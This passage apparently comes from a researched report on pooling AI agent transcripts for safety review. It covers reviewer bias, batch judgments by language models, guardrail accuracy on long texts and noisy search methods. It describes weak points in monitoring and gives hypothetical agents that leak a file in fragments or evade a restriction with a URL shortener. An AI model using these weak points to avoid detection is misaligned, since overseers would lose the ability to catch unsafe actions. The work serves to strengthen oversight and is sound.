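In AI oversight, pool size affects some ways of missing an unsafe item more than others. If an AI summarizes each transcript separately, it is equally likely to leave out the unsafe detail whether the reviewer sees one summary or 32. This resembles the model in which each positive fails to register with probability u, and smaller pools would not help. If the AI instead writes one report on the whole pool, the transcripts share limited space, so Hwang's model is probably closer. Nobody appears to have measured u for summaries of unsafe transcripts, or how the sensitivity of whole-pool reports changes with pool size.

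The loss from averaging is better documented, though only for automated reviewers. Liang and Zou measured it for images, and Kramár and colleagues for long prompts. A company that gives each group of transcripts an average risk score would probably have the same problem, and could avoid it by reporting the group's highest score instead.

Some harm, like that of the click farm, is spread so thinly that no single item looks unsafe. For example, an agent might leak a confidential file in ten fragments, each in a different transcript. The closest mathematical model is threshold group testing, which Damaschke introduced in 2006. *Improved Constructions for Non-adaptive Threshold Group Testing* (2010) explains that a test in this model is negative if the number of positives in the pool is at or below a lower limit, positive if it is at or above an upper limit, and can give either result in between.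 Ordinary group testing is the special case with limits of zero and one. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* (2026) describes a related version based on concentration, and gives the example of a standard coronavirus test that needed at least 100 copies of viral RNA per milliliter.

If a reviewer must see at least two of the ten fragments together to recognize the leak, random pools of 32 will probably miss it, because the chance that at least one of the 313 pools contains two or more fragments is only about 13%. For an even chance of containing at least two fragments, a single random pool would need about 1,600 transcripts, and for at least five it would need about 4,500. Grouping transcripts by user, as Anthropic's monitoring system does, would be more practical.

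The evidence on thinly spread harm is limited. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on synthetic conversations that began innocently and gradually became malicious. The probe based on rolling averages missed 26% of these attacks, compared with 3% of the attacks hidden in long prompts. This suggests that gradual harm is harder to detect, but the conversations did eventually become explicit, so they don't fully test harm that stays thinly spread. There appear to be no measurements for human reviewers of AI transcripts.

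The usual ways of searching a flagged pool are also less reliable when the harm is spread across several items. If a reviewer needs to see two fragments together to recognize the harm, and the pool contains exactly two, splitting the pool in half will separate them about half the time. Both halves then look clean, and the reviewer may conclude that the original flag was a false alarm.

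## How well people and language models judge many items at once

A reviewer can miss an unsafe transcript even when the pool includes it unchanged, because they stop reading too soon or have come to expect every pool to be clean. Psychologists have measured both problems, though with letters, luggage X-rays and mammograms rather than transcripts. Most of the evidence on language models comes from batch classification.

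### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did (cited in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

Two changes in behavior seem to cause the effect. People give up sooner, so they inspect less before answering "absent". They also demand stronger evidence before answering "present", which psychologists call a shift in criterion. A stricter criterion is different from poorer discrimination, which is a reduced ability to tell targets from everything else.

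Suppose an observer's impression of each display is a normally distributed score that averages three standard deviations higher when the display contains a target. An observer who reports a target whenever the score exceeds the midpoint between the two averages misses about 7% of targets and raises false alarms on about 7% of displays without one. If the observer raises this threshold by about one standard deviation, misses rise to 30% and false alarms fall below 1%. The observer can still tell the two kinds of display apart as well as before, but misses more targets, and misses are the mistakes that matter most in oversight.

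*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and a prevalence near 50%. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly toward answering "absent", by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Novices and professionals such as radiologists did not differ significantly, so experience alone probably does not protect a reviewer from the effect.

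The shift was larger, by about 0.97 standard deviations, when people learned after every display whether they had been right. This feedback mostly confirms that a display was clean. People who oversee AI rarely get such feedback because nobody knows the right answer, so laboratory studies may exaggerate their bias. When people sort ambiguous items into categories, withholding feedback can even reverse the effect. As one category becomes rare, people start to include items they would once have left out. A reviewer who sees almost no serious violations might similarly begin to flag trivial ones.

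The true shift may also be smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which is a sign of publication bias, and Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, since their model predicts that nearly all future studies will find a shift toward "absent".

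### What pooling might do to this bias

Pooling should reduce the bias because it makes positive answers more common, though nobody appears to have tested this. With pools of 32, the share of queries whose right answer is "yes" rises from 0.1% to about 3.2%. Two ways of estimating the benefit give very different results.

The optimistic estimate assumes a reviewer who minimizes mistakes, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and so sets the threshold according to the odds that an item is unsafe. If unsafe items again score three standard deviations higher than safe ones, this reviewer misses 79% of them at a prevalence of 0.1% but only 36% of unsafe pools at 3.2%, assuming a pool is as easy to judge as a single transcript. Real people probably gain less from pooling because they adjust their threshold less. At a prevalence of 1%, the assumed reviewer would miss about half of the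 targets, while people in the original experiment missed 30%.

The pessimistic estimate uses the trend that Caruso and colleagues found across studies. Each extra percentage point of difference in prevalence increased the shift by about 0.054 standard deviations. Raising the prevalence from 0.1% to 3.2% would reduce the shift by only about 0.17, less than a tenth of the average effect. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis were between 2% and 5%, so psychologists found the strong bias at about the prevalence that pools of 32 would create. Few studies tested prevalences below 1%, so it is hard to say how much worse reviewing items one at a time would be.

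Splitting a flagged pool should help more. When a reviewer knows that a pool of 32 transcripts includes an unsafe one, each half has about an even chance of containing it, so the reviewer no longer has reason to expect a "no" just because unsafe transcripts are rare. About 40% of 512-transcript pools contain an unsafe transcript even before any are flagged, but they take far longer to read.

### Larger pools, tired reviewers and second targets

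Experiments with letter displays give a rough idea of how people do when they have more items to search. In Peltier and Becker (2017), *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 students looked for a T among 24 shapes, the rest of which resembled an L. The share of Ts they found, minus their false alarm rate, was 0.56 when half the displays contained a T and 0.40 when a tenth did.

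Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, used displays of 12 items in some experiments and 24 in another. People took about 2.7 seconds to dismiss a target-free display of 12 items and about 7 seconds to dismiss one of 24. They found about 69% of the targets in the smaller displays and 68% in the larger ones, so the larger displays apparently took longer to search but didn't make people less accurate. These were separate experiments, though, and the one with 24 items also tracked people's eyes, which may have made them more careful.

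The eye tracker showed that people looked directly at only 16 or 17 of the 24 items before answering "absent". They missed the target in 32% of the displays that had one. They never looked at it in about 18% of these displays, and in the other 14% they looked at it without recognizing it. A reviewer who skipped the same share of a pool would open about 22 of 32 transcripts and leave almost a third of the unsafe ones unread. Skipping could cause more misses with transcripts than with letters, because people can sometimes rule out a letter without looking directly at it.

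A company could record which transcripts a reviewer has opened and accept a "no" only after the reviewer has opened them all. But a reviewer can open a transcript without reading it, and milder versions of this remedy have not worked well. Becker and colleagues report that people did not search more thoroughly when shown which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, and the effect did not shrink. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and showing the display in two halves did not help either. This last result suggests that splitting a pool across smaller screens will do little by itself if targets stay just as rare.

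Changing the question worked better. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, people had to choose the item in each display that most resembled the target, even when no target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. The effect returned when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. A company could ask reviewers to name the most suspicious transcript in every pool of 32 and have someone study all 313 choices, which would take about 52 hours at ten minutes each. At most ten of the 313 would be unsafe, so whoever studied them could face the same bias again.

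Evidence about fatigue is thinner. Peltier and Becker gave their students a monotonous 15-minute task and found that accuracy differed on average by only about two percentage points between the first and last quarters. Fifteen minutes is very short compared with the days someone may spend reading transcripts. Kunar and colleagues note that vigilance often declines over time in laboratory studies, but may not when professionals read mammograms, perhaps because the work matters to them. In one of their own experiments, people missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task. Pooling replaces many short decisions with fewer long ones, which could increase or reduce fatigue.

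Individual reviewers are also likely to differ widely. Peltier and Becker cite a study of 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own data, how well people found common targets correlated at 0.67 with how well they found rare ones. A company could therefore test candidate reviewers on transcripts of which half are unsafe, which takes far less time than waiting for them to see enough rare cases.

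A reviewer may also find one unsafe transcript and stop looking for others. Radiologists know this problem well, but nobody appears to have measured it for pools of AI transcripts. It should matter little in two-stage pooling, where a single "yes" sends every transcript in the pool to individual review. The risk is greater if the reviewer only points to the unsafe transcript and the company accepts the rest as clean. Among random pools with at least one unsafe transcript, few pools of 32 contain a second, but about 23% of pools of 512 do, and the share would be higher if unsafe transcripts were clustered.

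### Planting known targets

The most promising remedy for the low-prevalence effect is to add targets. Airports already do this with software that projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterward that the threat was artificial. Airports use it mainly to train and check staff, but Becker and colleagues wanted to know whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

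In the first experiment, 102 students judged 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. They also did the same task with 50 extra displays, called probe trials, which were followed by feedback. Some students got probes that all contained a T and were scattered through the session, while others got them in one block, with a T in half of them. Both arrangements raised the share of real targets that people found, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. In the later eye-tracking experiment, scattered probes raised the share found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

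The benefit depended on which letters the researchers planted in the probes. When students looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit was largest for a letter that appeared in all the probes and absent for a letter that never appeared in them. Eye tracking suggests that the probes guided attention more than they encouraged thoroughness. With probes, people looked at about the same number of items as before, but they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the probes.

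This is a serious limitation for AI oversight. If a company plants transcripts in which agents leak passwords, reviewers will probably get better at noticing leaked passwords, but not at noticing an agent that uses a URL shortener to evade a restriction. Becker and colleagues raise the same concern about luggage, where threats can look very different. They also mention evidence that broad categories can guide a search, so varied examples of "weapons" might help people notice weapons in general. It is unknown whether varied examples of unsafe behavior would help reviewers notice unsafe behavior in general.

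Feedback helped but was not essential. In the last experiment, probes without feedback still improved detection of the letter that appeared most often in them, which suggests that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common. This would make them easier to use in oversight, because reviewers would not need to know which pools the company had planted.

Pooling could greatly reduce the number of probes needed. The first experiment used one probe for every five real displays. At that ratio, reviewing 10,000 transcripts one at a time would require 2,000 planted ones. With 313 pools, the company would need only 63 extra pools, each containing one planted transcript and filled out with transcripts that reviewers had already cleared. About 19% of all pools would then be positive. Planting an unsafe transcript in a real pool would avoid the extra queries, but a reviewer might then answer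 "yes" only because of the planted one, and somebody would have to judge the rest of the pool again.

Deceiving reviewers about their performance is a worse option. Kunar and colleagues asked people to look for cancer in 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed it. People who were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers, twice the supposed average, then missed fewer but raised more false alarms. They did not get better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. When the false feedback covered both kinds of error, false alarms rose and misses did not fall.

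### Labeling many items in one prompt

Adding more items to a prompt can change a language model's answers. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,962 tweets that human experts had already classified. Eight models from four companies labeled the tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. The labels covered whether a tweet was about content moderation, whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution, its stance and its topic.

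For six of the eight models, accuracy in batches of 100 stayed within two percentage points of accuracy on single tweets. Batching also cut token use by more than 80%, because the instructions appeared once per batch instead of once per tweet. In batches of 1,000, most models lost between five and nine points on the yes-or-no question of whether a tweet was relevant. Two small reasoning models from OpenAI, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points overall at the largest sizes, partly because their answers were no longer in a usable format. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points.

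The models could also answer several questions about each tweet at once. With ten questions, accuracy stayed within 2.2 points of its single-question level in every model except GPT-5-nano. With 25, most models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points. The loss came from the number of questions rather than the length of the prompt, since it did not occur when a prompt of the same length asked only four questions. This matters for a query such as "is anything here unsafe?", which may contain dozens of implicit questions on topics such as leaks, sabotage and evasion.

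Other studies also found that moderate batches often do little harm to average accuracy. *Navigating the Prompt Space* found that some larger batch size was more accurate than single-item prompts in more than half of the configurations tested, though accuracy fell clearly in batches of 1,000.

The decline in *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) was steepest for GPT-4o, the older of the two models tested. How large a batch a model can handle also depends on the task. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (Xu, Zhao and Xie, 2026), models from the Qwen3 family sorted news stories reliably in batches of just under 16 but solved math problems reliably only in batches of fewer than eight. Accuracy dropped sharply in larger batches, most of all for the smallest model. Judging what an agent did over several hours is probably more like solving math problems than sorting news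 stories.

Averages can also hide failures on particular tasks. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, tested batches of ten on 34 political science classification tasks. Five models that ran on a laptop did almost as well on average as with single items. But one of them, Gemma 4 26B, gave unusable output for 72% of the items in a task about requests for government information, and another, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did so for 51% of the items in a task about protests. In a separate test, the commercial model GPT-5.5 failed on 68% of the protest items in batches of ten and 40% in batches of 20. With single items, fewer than one output in a thousand was unusable across the whole benchmark. A program can detect these failures and resubmit the items one at a time, but it cannot detect a well-formed answer that is wrong.

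These studies do not settle whether a model can judge a pool of transcripts. A tweet is a sentence or two, while one transcript may be longer than a batch of 1,000 tweets. The classes were also common. In the yes-or-no task, 59% of the tweets were relevant. If only ten of 10,000 transcripts are unsafe, a model that passes everything is 99.9% accurate, so a two-point loss in accuracy is almost no guide to how many of the ten a model would find. Finally, the models labeled every item, whereas a pooled query requires one answer about the whole set. Labeling each item might be easier, because it forces the model to consider them all, or harder, because the model has to keep track of many separate answers.

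### Verdicts that depend on the other items

A model's accuracy can stay stable even when its verdicts on individual items change from batch to batch. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small open models judge whether 2,000 social-media comments were harmful and grade 2,000 short student answers. They put the items into random batches of 25, then shuffled them into new batches and asked again. Between 11% and 22% of the decisions changed. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions.

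This effect barely showed in AUROC, the usual measure of quality. For the comments, AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random harmful comment above a random harmless one. Across both tasks, batching changed it by no more than 0.033 for the five small models. But many items lie close to the line between harmful and harmless, so a small change in score can reverse a decision. In Xie and Alanwar's model, the number of reversals grows with the square root of the variation due to the batch. With the cutoff at the midpoint, 4.5% of decisions differ between batches if the batch accounts for 1% of the variation in scores, and about 14% differ if it accounts for 10%.

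Changing the batch affected clear cases much less. When the models decided whether a review was favorable, new batches changed fewer than 4% of decisions. A blatant break-in would probably get the same verdict in most pools, but a borderline workaround might pass in one pool and fail in another. This inconsistency is dangerous when pools overlap, because the COMP rule clears a transcript as soon as one of its pools passes.

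Some models also became more lenient in batches. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when it judged them one at a time and 31% in batches, and Granite went from 59% to 43%. Three of the four larger models also flagged fewer comments, by 9 to 17 percentage points. Their AUROC did not fall, so they still ranked the comments about as well, but their threshold for flagging was higher. This resembles the shift in criterion that psychologists find in people, although the cause may be different.

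In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), four models corrected grammar in batches of up to 120 sentences. As the batches grew, a larger share of the models' corrections were right, but the models left more of the mistakes uncorrected. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that their small models caught a larger share of harmful sentences when given sentences one at a time than in a list.

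A company can partly correct for leniency by asking for scores and setting a lower threshold for batches, but the influence of neighboring items is harder to remove. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt and storing the model's processing of the shared instructions so that the model doesn't repeat it for each item. This recovers most of the savings from batching, so when the reviewer is a language model, pooling has less to offer than the 80% in Pipal and colleagues' title suggests.

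### One verdict on a long text

Guardrail models, which are language models that label a whole text as safe or unsafe, come closer to answering a pooled query. *LongGuard* (2026) tested how text length affects their accuracy. As texts grew from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the share of unsafe texts that the models recognized fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of safe texts they recognized fell by only 1.3 points. Because false alarms barely increased, a company that tracked only those would hardly notice that its monitor was missing more unsafe texts.

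Most of the loss came from the harmless text around the harmful passage. Recognition fell from about 85% to 68% when the researchers lengthened a text by repeating the harmful passage, and to about 25% when they added harmless material instead. The models recognized 74% of unsafe user prompts if the harmful part made up at least half of the text, but only 32% if it made up less than 0.5%. In a pool of 32 transcripts of equal length, the unsafe transcript is about 3% of the text, and the unsafe lines may make up far less.

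Long transcripts also make it harder to say where something went wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asked models to judge each step in records of agents using tools and to find the first error. In the longest quarter of the records, the models had particular trouble finding the first error, while their judgments of individual steps suffered less. Frontier models generally handled these long records better than small open models did.

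Together, these results favor a monitor that reads each transcript separately over one that reads a pool as a single long document. There appears to be no published test of either method using current frontier models and a set of agent transcripts in which only one in a thousand is unsafe.

### Faults that only a comparison can reveal

Reading transcripts together can reveal faults that are invisible in any single one. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studied a service that many customers share. If a customer asks for a stored detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives someone else's, it has leaked private data. A reader can't tell this from the conversation alone when the two addresses are equally plausible.

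Xu measured monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they block and the share of clean sessions they approve. Guessing gives 50%. For a monitor that sees one session, the highest possible balanced accuracy is

1/2 + TV/2,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different leaking and clean sessions look. It is 0 if they look statistically identical and 1 if they never look alike. At 0, no monitor can beat guessing, however capable it is.

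The company can get the missing information by repeating the same request while changing only the other customers' data. If the stated address changes too, it must depend on data that should not have influenced it. The table gives the average balanced accuracy of the language models Xu tested.

| What the monitor saw | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 50.5% | 50.4% |
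| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One session and the customer's true data | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitors had to imagine the second run, which did not help. Seeing two real runs helped only moderately until the instructions said exactly what to compare. Specific instructions also helped with faults visible in a single session. When the assistant gave a blood type as a delivery address, the models averaged only 60.9%, although a 20-line program could catch every case. Asking whether the answer was the right kind of information raised the average among seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. A reviewer who gets several runs of one task probably also needs a more specific question than "is anything here unsafe?"

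Longer sessions hurt some monitors but not others. Xu extended the sessions from 2 to 64 turns and gave seven models both runs and the comparison rule. Five did as well as before or better. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, had been nearly perfect on short sessions but lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance. The models in this study are well behind current ones, so these figures are weak evidence of how a new monitor would perform, but they are a good reason to test it on sessions as long as those it will judge.

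If 10,000 transcripts are pooled at random in groups of 32, two that need to be compared have about a 0.3% chance of landing in the same pool. The company would have to pair them deliberately and decide which differences count. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested detail, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they looked for any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean sessions, because two runs of the same request seldom produce identical wording.

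## How errors build up across stages and how to correct them

In two-stage pooling, a reviewer has to flag an unsafe transcript's pool and then the transcript itself. If each happens with probability 0.9 and the two are independent, the search finds 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of unsafe transcripts, compared with 90% for single review. Pikovski and Bentele (2020), in *Pooling of coronavirus tests under unknown prevalence*, give the general rule that two-stage pooling without dilution squares the sensitivity of a single test. If dilution lowers the sensitivity for pools to 0.8, the search finds only 72%.

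Splitting a pool takes more steps and misses more unsafe transcripts. After flagging a pool of 32, the reviewer needs five halvings to reach one transcript. A wrong "no" for the half with the unsafe transcript, or a wrong "yes" for the clean half, sends the search into the wrong half. If each answer is right 90% of the time, the initial flag and all five halvings are right with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. Pools of 512, which took the fewest queries when answers were perfect, need ten right answers, so the search finds only 35% of unsafe transcripts. To find 90% with ten answers, each would have to be right about 99% of the time.

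Halving also wrongly flags some safe transcripts, because it relies on the assumption that every flagged pool contains an unsafe one. When a pool is flagged by mistake, the search still ends at some transcript. A final check of that transcript would catch most of these mistakes, but for pools of 32, it adds a seventh step and lowers the share of unsafe transcripts found to 48%.

For this reason, Haber, Malinovsky and Albert (2020), in *Is Group Testing Ready for Prime-Time in Disease Identification?*, prefer Dorfman's two stages to designs with more stages and fewer tests. But even two stages can add errors. Daon and colleagues calculated that, for realistic coronavirus tests, the share of infected people who are missed is at least 60% higher with two-stage pooling than with single testing.

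### More queries but fewer false alarms

Errors also change the number of queries. Let s be the reviewer's sensitivity for pools and c their specificity. The formula that Haber and colleagues use for the expected number of queries per item is

1/k + s − (s + c − 1)(1 − p)ᵏ.

If s and c are both 1, this is Dorfman's formula. If both are 0.9, pools of 32 in the running example take about 1,565 queries instead of 628. The first stage still takes 313. The reviewer flags about nine of the ten positive pools, which adds 284 single reviews, slightly fewer than before. But the reviewer also flags about 30 of the 303 clean pools, which adds another 969 single reviews.

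False alarms on pools therefore account for most of the work and limit how much pooling can save. If the reviewer wrongly flags a tenth of clean pools, about a tenth of the collection goes to the second stage, however rare unsafe behavior is and whatever the pool size. With a specificity of 99%, the total would be only 693 queries.

Yet the final list contains far fewer false alarms than single review would produce. A clean transcript reaches the list only if it is in a flagged pool, which happens about 12% of the time, and the reviewer then wrongly flags it by itself, which happens 10% of the time. This produces about 124 false alarms among the 9,990 clean transcripts, compared with 999 for single review. About 6% of the final flags are correct, compared with 0.9% for single review. Two-stage pooling removes false alarms but adds misses because the reviewer rechecks the transcripts in flagged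 pools and never returns to the pools that passed.

These figures assume, perhaps too optimistically, that a reviewer is as likely to flag a pool of 32 clean transcripts by mistake as a single clean one. If each clean transcript had a separate 10% chance of looking suspicious, and one suspicious transcript were enough to flag a pool, the reviewer would flag 97% of clean pools, and pooling would save almost nothing. The actual false-alarm rate probably depends on how the reviewer reads. In Liang and Zou's image test, the second stage reduced the final false-positive rate despite many false alarms on pools.

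### When the same mistake happens twice

A reviewer who doesn't recognize an evasion in a pool may well miss it again when reading the transcript on its own. This would violate the product rule's assumption that errors in the two reviews are independent.

Suppose a reviewer always misses the same 10% of unsafe transcripts, because they involve behaviors the reviewer never recognizes, and always catches the rest. The first stage loses that 10%, and the second loses nothing more. Two-stage pooling then finds 90% of unsafe transcripts, as many as single review, rather than the 81% obtained from the product rule (0.9 × 0.9).

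Most cases probably lie in between. If each unsafe transcript has its own probability of detection, which is the same at both stages, then the share that both stages detect is the average of the squared probabilities. This equals the square of the average probability plus the variance. The product rule leaves out the variance, so it understates sensitivity whenever some transcripts are harder to detect than others.

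Repeating a review helps less when reviewers make the same mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or about 97%. Reviewers with identical blind spots give the same verdict every time, so their majority is still right only 90% of the time. The table shows three reasons a reviewer might miss 10% of unsafe transcripts.

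| Cause of the misses | Found by one review | Found by two-stage pooling | Found by a majority of three | Limit with more reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 90% | 81% | 97% | 100% |
| Half chance, half blind spots | 90% | 85% | 94% | 95% |
| Blind spots | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In medicine, errors depend on the item being tested. Burtniak and colleagues and *Performance of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests* both report that pooled coronavirus tests missed only pools containing weak samples. *Correlation Improves Group Testing* accordingly models the chance of detection as a function of viral load, so a weak sample is at risk of being missed in both stages. Daon and colleagues urge researchers to scrutinize the assumption, which goes back to Dorfman, that tests are independent. No one appears to have measured how often people reviewing AI transcripts make the same mistakes.

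A company could test whether reviewers miss the same transcripts by planting 200 unsafe ones and giving them to two reviewers who each miss about 10%. Both reviewers would miss about two of the same transcripts if their errors are independent, and about 20 if they have the same blind spots. Haber and colleagues warn that measuring the error rates of pooled medical tests takes so many samples that only the largest screening programs could do it. Planting transcripts is probably cheaper than finding positive blood samples, but it can only reveal blind spots for behavior that somebody thought to plant.

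### Asking the same question again

*False Negative Mitigation in Group Testing for COVID-19 Screening*, by Alizad-Rahvar, Vafadar and colleagues (2021), proposes testing each pool twice and counting it as positive if either result is positive. If each test misses 10% of positive pools and the errors are independent, both tests miss only 1%. Retesting only the pools that were negative the first time is just as sensitive and uses fewer tests.

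Taking a second look at pools works well in a laboratory because false positives are rare there. With no false positives, the second look would raise the total in the running example from about 596 queries to 928. But a reviewer who wrongly flags 10% of clean pools on each look will flag 19% of them at least once. The second stage then becomes so large that the total exceeds 2,700 queries.

A majority vote suits such a reviewer better. Two people judge each pool, and if they disagree, a third decides. This takes 2.18 queries per pool on average and gives a sensitivity and specificity of about 97%. The next table compares these options for the running example, assuming independent errors and a sensitivity and specificity of 90% for each query. The hours are based on half-minute summaries for pools and full transcripts for single reviews, with the same overhead as before.

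| Design | Queries | Unsafe transcripts found, out of 10 | False alarms | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single review | 10,000 | 9.0 | 999 | 1,667 |
| Pools of 32, every query once | 1,565 | 8.1 | 124 | 302 |
| Second look at pools that passed | 2,738 | 8.9 | 214 | 534 |
| Majority vote on pools only | 1,259 | 8.7 | 57 | 301 |
| Majority vote at both stages | 1,940 | 9.4 | 16 | 414 |

Taking a majority vote on each pool requires fewer queries in total than asking about each pool once, because it prevents about 22 false flags on clean pools, each of which would have led to 32 single reviews. The time stays about the same because reviewers have to read the summaries more than twice. Voting at both stages finds more unsafe transcripts than a single reviewer who reads everything, and takes a quarter of the time.

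All these gains shrink if the reviewers make the same mistakes, and pooling can cause this. If a summary leaves out the unsafe action, everyone who reads that summary will miss it. Laboratories have a similar problem. Alizad-Rahvar and colleagues attribute many false negatives to poor collection or storage of samples, and their example of repeated testing uses two separately collected samples. For transcripts, the second reviewer could read the original text or a new summary, ideally written by a different model. A company could also ask the second reviewer a different question, such as whether the agent got around any restriction.

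### Searching with doubtful answers

Majority voting uses as many queries on easy steps as on hard ones. Noisy binary search is more efficient because it keeps a probability for every item and never rules one out completely. After each answer, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, then queries a set that holds about half of the total probability.

Suppose a pool of 32 contains exactly one unsafe transcript and each answer is wrong 10% of the time. If the reviewer says "yes" to transcripts 1 to 16, the probability that the unsafe one is among them rises from 50% to 90%. Ordinary halving would permanently discard transcripts 17 to 32, while noisy binary search keeps them as candidates with a combined probability of 10%. The table shows what happens if the next three answers are all "no".

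| Answer | 1–8 | 9–12 | 13–16 | 17–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| "Yes" to 1–16 | 45% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 10% |
| "No" to 1–8 | 8% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 17% |
| "No" to 9–12 | 12.5% | 6% | 56% | 25% |
| "No" to 13–16 | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |

The four answers contradict one another because the reviewer found something in transcripts 1 to 16, then found nothing in any part of that group. Whichever transcript is unsafe, exactly one answer must be wrong, so the probabilities return to their starting values. The search has wasted four queries, but it can go back to transcripts 17 to 32. Halving would instead have identified a transcript between 13 and 16 as unsafe.

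Other methods explicitly backtrack. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (Teo and Scarlett, 2021) describes an algorithm by Feige and colleagues that arranges the items in a tree, where each branch holds half the items of the one above. The search moves down or back up the tree depending on the answers, until it settles on a single item with high probability.

*Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) shows how many queries the Bayesian method needs. With an error rate e, each answer gives at most 1 − H(e) bits of information, where H is the binary entropy. For an error rate of 10%, this is about 0.53 bits. Finding one item among 32 therefore takes about 9.4 queries instead of the five needed without errors, plus some more to be confident of the result.

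One of their guarantees gives an exact figure for queries that also let the reviewer say when the item asked about is the target. With such queries, finding the right item among 32 with 95% probability takes at most about 19 queries on average. Dorfman's second stage takes 32 single reviews and would find it only 90% of the time. If the guarantee carried over to ordinary pooled queries, combining this search with a majority vote on the first pools would take about 1,030 queries and find roughly 92% of the unsafe transcripts.

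A reviewer's misses and false alarms need not be equally common. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) links the number of queries to channel capacity, the most information one answer can carry, when the two error rates differ. For a reviewer with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the capacity is about 0.72 bits, so the basic number of queries needed to search 32 transcripts is about seven, down from 9.4 when both error rates are 10%.

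Teo and Scarlett extend the method to collections with several positives. Their simplest algorithm divides the items into as many groups as there are expected positives and tests each group repeatedly to see whether it contains any. It searches each positive group for the first positive item by testing whether there is one among the first i items. It then removes that item and tests the group again.

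The information-theoretic minimum for identifying all ten unsafe transcripts with near certainty is about 209 queries when 10% of answers are wrong, compared with 112 when answers are perfect. For large collections with very few positives, Teo and Scarlett's algorithm comes close to this kind of minimum. In their simulations with 500 items, ten positives and a 5% error rate, it needed significantly fewer tests than the best one-round methods they tried, and when it failed, it often misclassified only one item.

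The simulation drew every error independently, so it didn't test the effect of blind spots. If the reviewer can't recognize the unsafe transcript, Bayesian updating will count each repeated "no" as new evidence and assign more probability to the wrong conclusion. The amount of reading is another obstacle, because the algorithm would start with groups of 1,000 transcripts in the running example. For human reviewers, noisy binary search makes more sense inside a small pool that they have already flagged.

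### Overlapping pools that tolerate wrong answers

Reviewers can also correct errors in a single round if each transcript is in several pools. Alizad-Rahvar and colleagues do this for infection tests, with no more first-stage tests than ordinary pooling. They divide the samples into small groups, then mix each group with the next one, so every group is in two mixtures. If two neighboring mixtures test positive, the group they share is probably infected. If only one does, another mixture that should have tested positive must have been a false negative, so the laboratory individually tests every sample in both groups of the positive mixture. In a trial on 263 people, the method found two infections with 98 tests, 63% fewer than individual testing.

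Two pools per item can reveal a contradiction but not which answer is wrong. With three or more, the correct answers can outnumber the wrong one. COMP doesn't benefit from this because it clears an item as soon as one of its pools passes. If each transcript is in four pools and the reviewer flags positive pools 90% of the time, COMP keeps an unsafe transcript only if all four answers are right, which happens 66% of the time. NCOMP, a noise-tolerant version, could require only three flags out of four, which would keep 95% of unsafe transcripts.

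The drawback is more false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of clean pools, a clean transcript that shares no pool with an unsafe one has a 0.01% chance of getting four flags and a 0.37% chance of getting at least three. With pools of eight, the running example would produce only about 40 false alarms, but it would take 5,000 queries and about 500 hours with half-minute summaries, because reviewers would see every transcript four times. Majority voting at both stages finds about as many unsafe transcripts in 414 hours. Overlapping pools are therefore mainly useful for people who can't wait for a second round.

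The theory also favors several rounds. *Noisy Linear Group Testing* (Hintze, Krieg and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many tests it takes to classify every item correctly when prevalence stays constant and tests are sometimes wrong. For n items, the number grows in proportion to n ln n, so larger collections need more tests per item. Each positive item must appear in enough tests to rule out that it is clean, and a larger collection has more chances for an unlucky run of errors. Accepting a few misclassified items significantly reduces the number of tests needed.

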